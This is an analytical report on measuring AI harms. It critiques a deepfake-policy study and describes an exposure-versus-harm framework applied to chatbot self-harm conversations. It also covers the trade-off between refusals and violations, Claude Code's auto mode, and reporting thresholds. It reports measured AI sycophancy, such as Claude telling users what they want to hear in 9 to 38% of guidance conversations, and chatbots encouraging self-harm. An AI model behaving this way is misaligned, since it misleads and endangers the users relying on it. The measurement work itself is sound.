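Abraham and colleagues looked for the effects of 22 laws, platform policies and other events on deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database. For each event, they compared the three months before and after. They measured the number of incidents relative to the number they expected from interest in deepfake software and from web searches.

The measure fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020 (p = 0.002, corrected for multiple tests). It didn't fall significantly after the Bletchley Declaration (a 2023 international statement on AI safety) or after the EU's AI Act entered into force. Abraham and colleagues conclude that early rules for platforms reduced the risk, while broad frameworks failed because they can't reach anonymous users.

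The data are far too sparse for this conclusion. In 2020 the database gained only 0.2–0.3 deepfake incidents a month. At that rate, about half of all three-month periods would contain no incidents, so one or two news stories could determine the result. The researchers' own trend analysis also dates the start of the decline to July 2020, a month before TikTok's update.

The same method found a rise almost as large (1.77 standard deviations, p = 0.006) after Facebook launched a competition to build deepfake detectors in December 2019. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the competition led people to discover more deepfakes. But California's deepfake laws and Facebook's own ban came within six weeks of the launch, so the method can't separate their effects from the competition's.

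The result for the AI Act is also little evidence that the law failed. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its first prohibitions applied only from February 2025, after the three-month comparison had ended.

Abraham and colleagues say in an appendix that these comparisons are descriptive and that other events may overlap with them. A stronger test of TikTok's policy would compare views of deepfakes on TikTok with views on a platform that didn't change its rules.

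### Separating harm from exposure

In their 2026 framework, Mengesha and colleagues make a more modest comparison between two periods. The analyst first writes a question asking how many risk events occur per period among subjects with a given opportunity for harm. The question follows a format called SORT, which stands for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The opportunity defines the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm.

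The analyst then estimates both for each period from direct measurements if they exist, from a combination of indirect sources if they don't, and from expert judgement as a last resort. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should not give an estimate. The analyst uses the two trends to choose one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
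|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating: monitor closely | Receding: continue the current strategy |

A case is "unclassifiable" if the analyst can't determine one of the trends.

The method works best with good records. US regulators received 537 reports of crashes involving self-driving cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million over the same period, so the rate of reported crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles. The trend is therefore categorized as "mitigating", even though the number of reports nearly doubled.

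AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies were deliberately left unclassified. Recorded data breaches at these companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Nobody had counted attempted attacks, so there was no usable exposure figure either.

### The self-harm case

The framework's main example asks how many conversations each year involve a US user seeking support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot that encourages it or fails to discourage it. Mengesha and colleagues built their estimates in three steps:

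1. They estimated that weekly US users of chatbots grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week. This gave an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

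Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per exposure fell by about 44%. The framework again classifies this as "mitigating", though its uncertainty calculation assigns that category only 58.6% of the weight, with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

The failure shares in the third step come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million aren't credible estimates of harm. OpenAI warned against reading those error rates as production rates, and repeated the warning for similar tests in its system card for GPT-5.6.

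The 0.15% in the second step comes from production traffic, but it is a single estimate from October 2025. Because the calculation applies it to both years, the threefold rise in exposure reflects only the estimated growth in users.

The trend could be right even if the harm totals are wrong. If the true failure share had always been a tenth of the share on the test, both totals would be ten times smaller, but harm per exposure would still have fallen by 44%. However, failure rates on tests and in production don't reliably move together. Williams and colleagues report that failures on a hard self-harm test fell from 5.1% for GPT-5 to 1.3% for GPT-5.4, a drop of about 75%. In production, unsafe help with self-harm fell from 5.6 to 3.7 per 100,000 replies, a drop of 34%. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, test failures rose by about 40% while the production rate barely changed. The comparison is imperfect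 because the production rate also depends on how often users raise the subject.

OpenAI's separate estimate that undesired responses about self-harm fell by 65% in production allows a rough check. Suppose the failure share stayed constant until October 2025 and then fell by 65%, and a third of the year's relevant conversations came after the drop. The average failure share in 2025 would be about 22% lower than in 2024, and harm would have grown by a factor of about 2.3. The category would still be "mitigating", but the improvement would be half as large. The check also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT, whose share of users was shrinking.

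The number of users who talk about suicide very probably rose, because their share would have had to fall by two-thirds to offset the growth in users. The number of harmful conversations probably rose too. ChatGPT probably became safer per conversation in late 2025, but there is little evidence about 2024 or other chatbots.

These conclusions can support different decisions. A developer might keep the update that made each conversation safer, while a health department prepares for more people to be harmed. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a problem described as "mitigating" can still be large and growing.

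### Refusals and violations are one decision

A developer can nearly always reduce violations by refusing more requests, so it should judge both rates together. The earlier example had 200 violations and 5,000 unwarranted refusals in a million requests. A stricter filter would prevent 60 of the violations but add 1,000 unwarranted refusals, or about 17 for each violation prevented.

If $h_v$ is the average harm from a violation and $h_r$ the average harm from an unwarranted refusal, the filter is worthwhile when

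$$60\,h_v > 1{,}000\,h_r$$

A violation therefore has to be at least 17 times as harmful as an unwarranted refusal. In the next table, one unit of harm is the harm done by one ordinary unwarranted refusal, such as when a student has to look something up elsewhere.

| What the filter prevents and blocks | Harm prevented | Harm added | Use the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 crude jokes, each as harmful as 2 refusals | 120 | 1,000 | No |
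| 60 pieces of dangerous medical advice, each as harmful as 100 refusals | 6,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 59 crude jokes and one useful answer about making a weapon, as harmful as 50,000 refusals | 50,118 | 1,000 | Yes |
| The same medical advice, but 50 of the refusals stop urgent help and are each 200 times as harmful as the rest | 6,000 | 10,950 | No |

The weights are value judgements that people will disagree about, but writing them down at least shows what the disagreement is. In the third row, for example, almost the whole case for the filter depends on one event, so the developer should check that the event was real and that the user couldn't easily have found the answer elsewhere.

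The estimate of 60 prevented violations is also uncertain. If its 95% interval runs from 20 to 100, the filter adds between 10 and 50 unwarranted refusals for each violation it prevents. A developer that requires fewer than 30 doesn't yet know whether to use the filter.

A developer should weigh each further increase in strictness separately. Suppose an even stricter setting would prevent another 20 violations and add another 4,000 unwarranted refusals. The two steps together would add an average of about 63 refusals per violation prevented, but the second step alone would add 200. A developer that considers one violation as bad as 100 unwarranted refusals should take the first step but not the second.

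### Which policies have changed because of measured rates?

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default permission setting in its coding agent, Claude Code, for most individual and team plans. The agent previously asked users to approve its actions, but in auto mode an automated check makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, and argues that review can become a habit.

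Most of the commands were probably safe, so the 97% alone doesn't show that users were careless. The company had stronger evidence from a test with 1,053 paid participants, where researchers disguised a dangerous command as a routine request. People caught it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode caught it 89% of the time. People who had already seen more than 50 prompts caught it about 5% of the time. The test directly compares sensitivity on the same kind of event, and it supports the change as long as auto mode doesn't block too many safe commands.

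Anthropic also says that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. This is weaker evidence, because the most productive programmers may have been the first to switch it on. A staggered release would have separated that explanation from an effect of auto mode itself.

Measured rates also influenced how Anthropic trains Claude. The company studied conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, checking for sycophancy, or telling users what they wanted to hear. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations, despite having a lower rate than spirituality. For example, if 8,000 conversations were about relationships and 1,000 about spirituality, those rates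 would give 2,000 sycophantic conversations about relationships and 380 about spirituality.

Anthropic then added training data on relationship guidance for Claude Opus 4.7, whose sycophancy rate in that area was half that of Opus 4.6. The new data may well have helped, but the models could also differ in other ways that affect the rate. To isolate the data's effect, the company would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the data and one without.

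### Should developers publish absolute rates and fixed thresholds?

Outsiders can estimate how many people a problem affects from an absolute rate, but not from a percentage fall. Absolute rates also make forecasts checkable. In their GPT-5.4 study, Williams and colleagues corrected errors that included a GPT-5.2 rate of 74 invented facts per 100,000 replies, which should have been 267.7. The wrong figure would have made the rate appear to quadruple, when it actually rose by a fifth. Because they published both numbers, readers can see how much the mistake mattered.

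OpenAI has since published estimates of this kind in the system card for GPT-5.5, which gives the expected share of all the model's outputs that would break each content policy. The estimates don't account for OpenAI's other safeguards, so the company expects users to experience lower rates.

Developers have reasonable arguments for keeping some rates private. Pinterest withholds absolute rates for sensitive policies, citing regulatory and legal obligations. Detailed rates for dangerous requests could show attackers which safeguards are weakest. Readers will also rank companies by their published rates, even when the definitions differ, and a developer with a more sensitive grader will look worse than one whose grader misses most violations. But a developer can give any rates it withholds from the public to a regulator or an independent auditor.

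A fixed threshold commits the developer to a response before it knows the result, which makes an inconvenient rate harder to explain away. It also creates an incentive to change what counts as a violation. Suppose a company promises to restrict a product if violations exceed 10 per 100,000 conversations, and then measures 12. It could reclassify some borderline answers as acceptable and report 9, or it could make the system refuse more requests.

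A threshold for violations needs to be paired with a limit on unwarranted refusals. The threshold should also depend on severity. One confirmed case of serious help with a biological weapon could justify an immediate review, whereas ten needless requests for confirmation per 100,000 replies probably wouldn't. Someone outside the company should approve any change to the definition, grader or denominator.

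The rule also has to allow for sampling error. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a compliant company with a true rate of 9 violations per 100,000 will have more than ten violations, and fail, 29% of the time. A company over the limit, with a true rate of 12, will have ten or fewer, and pass, 35% of the time.

For serious violations, a policy could require the company to show that the upper confidence limit is below the threshold. If the company found no violations in 10,000 conversations, its upper limit would be 30 per 100,000 by the rule of three, so it would have to grade more conversations to meet a lower threshold. If restrictions instead required proof that the rate was above the threshold, the company could avoid them by grading few conversations.
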